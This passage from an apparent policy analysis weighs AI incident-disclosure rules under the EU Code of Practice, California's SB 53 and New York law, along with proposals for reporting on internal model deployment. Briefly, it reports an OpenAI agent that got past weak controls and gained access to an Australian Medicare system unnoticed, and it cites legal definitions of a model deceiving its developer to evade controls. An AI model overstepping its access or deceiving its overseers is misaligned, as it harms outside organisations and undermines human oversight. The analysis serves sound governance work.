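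The rules would have made no difference to the Hugging Face disclosure and at most one day's difference to Anthropic's. In the Medicare case, the AI Office would have been told 24 days before Australia was, and California's officials 14 days before. New York's limit, if it had applied, would have required a report by about 15 August, 26 days before the email.

However, the reports would have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, and the victim was in Canberra. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to its own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. Australia would have benefited only if one of the recipients had chosen to contact its government.

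It is also generous to assume that the incidents qualify under California's law. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could argue that an agent that merely got past weak controls did not meet this description. The European definition fits better because it expressly includes cyberattacks, but it is less clear how it applies to a test that harmed an organisation outside the EU.

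### Proposals to open up internal deployment

All three cases involve something that happened inside a company before a release or without one. In their 2025 study of internal deployment, Stix and colleagues recommended that developers prepare a system card before they start using a highly advanced model internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They looked at the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where duties can begin well before a product reaches the market. They also suggested that companies offer transparency in exchange for access to energy and government help with security.

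METR argued in January 2025 that developers should, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. One reason is that a company can withdraw a model from customers, but somebody can steal the weights as soon as they exist, so a report on release day is too late to help with that danger.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, turned these ideas into a list of questions. They cover any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Some of the questions bear directly on capability surprises:

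- How does the internal model differ from public ones, and has there been a step change in an area such as hacking?
- How does it score on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research?
- What share of the company's internal computation for running models goes to unreleased ones?
- For how long does the model work without human steering: seconds, minutes, hours or days?

Under the proposal, a company would report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. For Mythos Preview, this would probably have meant a report around 24 February, so disclosure would not have depended on chance timing. But the benchmarks that Charnock and colleagues suggest cover software engineering and machine-learning research, so the scores would not have revealed the exploits. Officials would have learned of them if they had asked the question about step changes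 again in March.

### The case against telling

Companies' most common objection to disclosure is that it gives away trade secrets. If a developer reports its compute use, rivals may learn of a new pretraining run long before the model's release. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and propose giving sensitive details to regulators or to third parties under confidentiality agreements, with summaries for everyone else. Information about how a new model relates to older ones could become public after a short delay. This works well for a government that wants to prepare, but it gives independent forecasters and researchers little new information.

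Disclosure could also speed up the race. If one company announces that it has moved much of its computation to internal research, others may feel forced to do the same. McCandlish made a related argument for Anthropic's redactions. The risk seems real for training methods and resource plans, but weaker for test results. Learning that a rival's model can break into a browser confirms that this is possible, but reveals little about how to train such a model.

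Redaction is the usual compromise, but the rules on it differ. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The European AI Office receives nearly everything. Readers can't judge whether a redaction is justified, so the compromise depends on an official or auditor who has seen the full text.

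METR acknowledged that secrecy about a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft. A reader responding to Transformer's call for openness worried that strict requirements might end up "driving models underground". Rules that apply only at release do create an incentive to hide models, because a company can avoid the rules by keeping a model to itself. Rules that cover internal use reduce that incentive.

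A more troubling objection is that reporting duties may discourage testing. Suppose a company thinks a test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous ability, and that acting on the discovery would cost $50 million in delays. The expected cost of running the test is $10 million. If the law only punishes hiding a result, the company can save that money by skipping the test. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which the smallest company subject to its main duties earns in under 18 hours. Even if the law required the test, the fine alone wouldn't make running it the cheaper choice.

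The European chapter deals with this by requiring testing. Signatories must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. SB 53 is weaker, but a company must still publish how it assesses risks and then follow its own framework. Charnock and colleagues also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. Fear of legal liability or of an accident probably deters companies more than the fines do.

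Even honest and complete reports don't help if nobody reads them. The chairs of the European drafting group wrote that the AI Office had exceptional staff but too few of them, and that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They wrote their chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

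They pointed to Britain's AISI as proof that a government can hire leading experts if it pays well and recruits quickly. AISI also tests models itself, so it can check a company's report instead of just filing it.

### Evidence on compliance

The record so far is thin because most of the duties are new. The Commission could not fine companies over these rules until 2 August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual summaries of incidents from January 2027. The information will be anonymised and combined, so outsiders may never learn from it which company reported what.

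Voluntary reporting had a mixed record. Google published safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, after both companies had promised the White House that they would report on significant new models. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

METR's review of Anthropic is the best test of whether a public risk report matches what a company believes. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research. That statement matched the company's central estimate, so it would probably qualify for the exemption, even though METR found that the report understated the acceleration. So a ban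 on false statements doesn't necessarily make a company reveal how close it thinks it is to a threshold.

The rules for selling shares seem to have worked better. Anthropic had to tell investors about the risks ahead, so its prospectus included expectations about future models that its latest system card had left out.

### What the company has not found out

The Medicare dates show how much delay a disclosure rule can remove. The Australian government received the email 83 days after the agent gained access, and the European deadline would have cut that by 24 days. For up to 54 of the remaining 59 days, OpenAI didn't know about the access. In Anthropic's earliest case, the company was unaware for about three months and told the public six days after finding out, so an even stricter deadline would have saved almost no time.

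Better monitoring is the remedy for the longer part of these delays. The Code of Practice asks signatories to set up ways to track relevant information before a serious incident, because that information may otherwise be scattered or lost. Such a system should catch warnings like OpenAI's in May and June, though somebody would still have to recognise what they meant.

Unforeseen abilities are harder to reveal through disclosure rules, because there may be no record of them to search. The European chapter requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". This could help developers notice a model's abilities sooner, and might have led to earlier discovery of something like the step-by-step prompt for GPT-3, but it can't find abilities in models that don't exist yet.

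The tier estimates may help with that problem, because a regulator can check them against what happens. Suppose companies submit eight estimates, each giving a 10% chance of reaching a new tier within a year, and the new tier is reached in four cases. If the estimates were well calibrated and the outcomes independent, four or more would happen only about once in 200 times. The regulator would have good evidence that developers were underestimating their progress, and could ask for larger safety margins.

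The outcomes would not be independent, since one new training method could push several companies over the line together. A single year's results would therefore be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. Under the chapter, companies are already expected to consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" when they set their margins. But they don't have to publish their estimates alongside the outcomes, so outsiders may not find out how often they were wrong.
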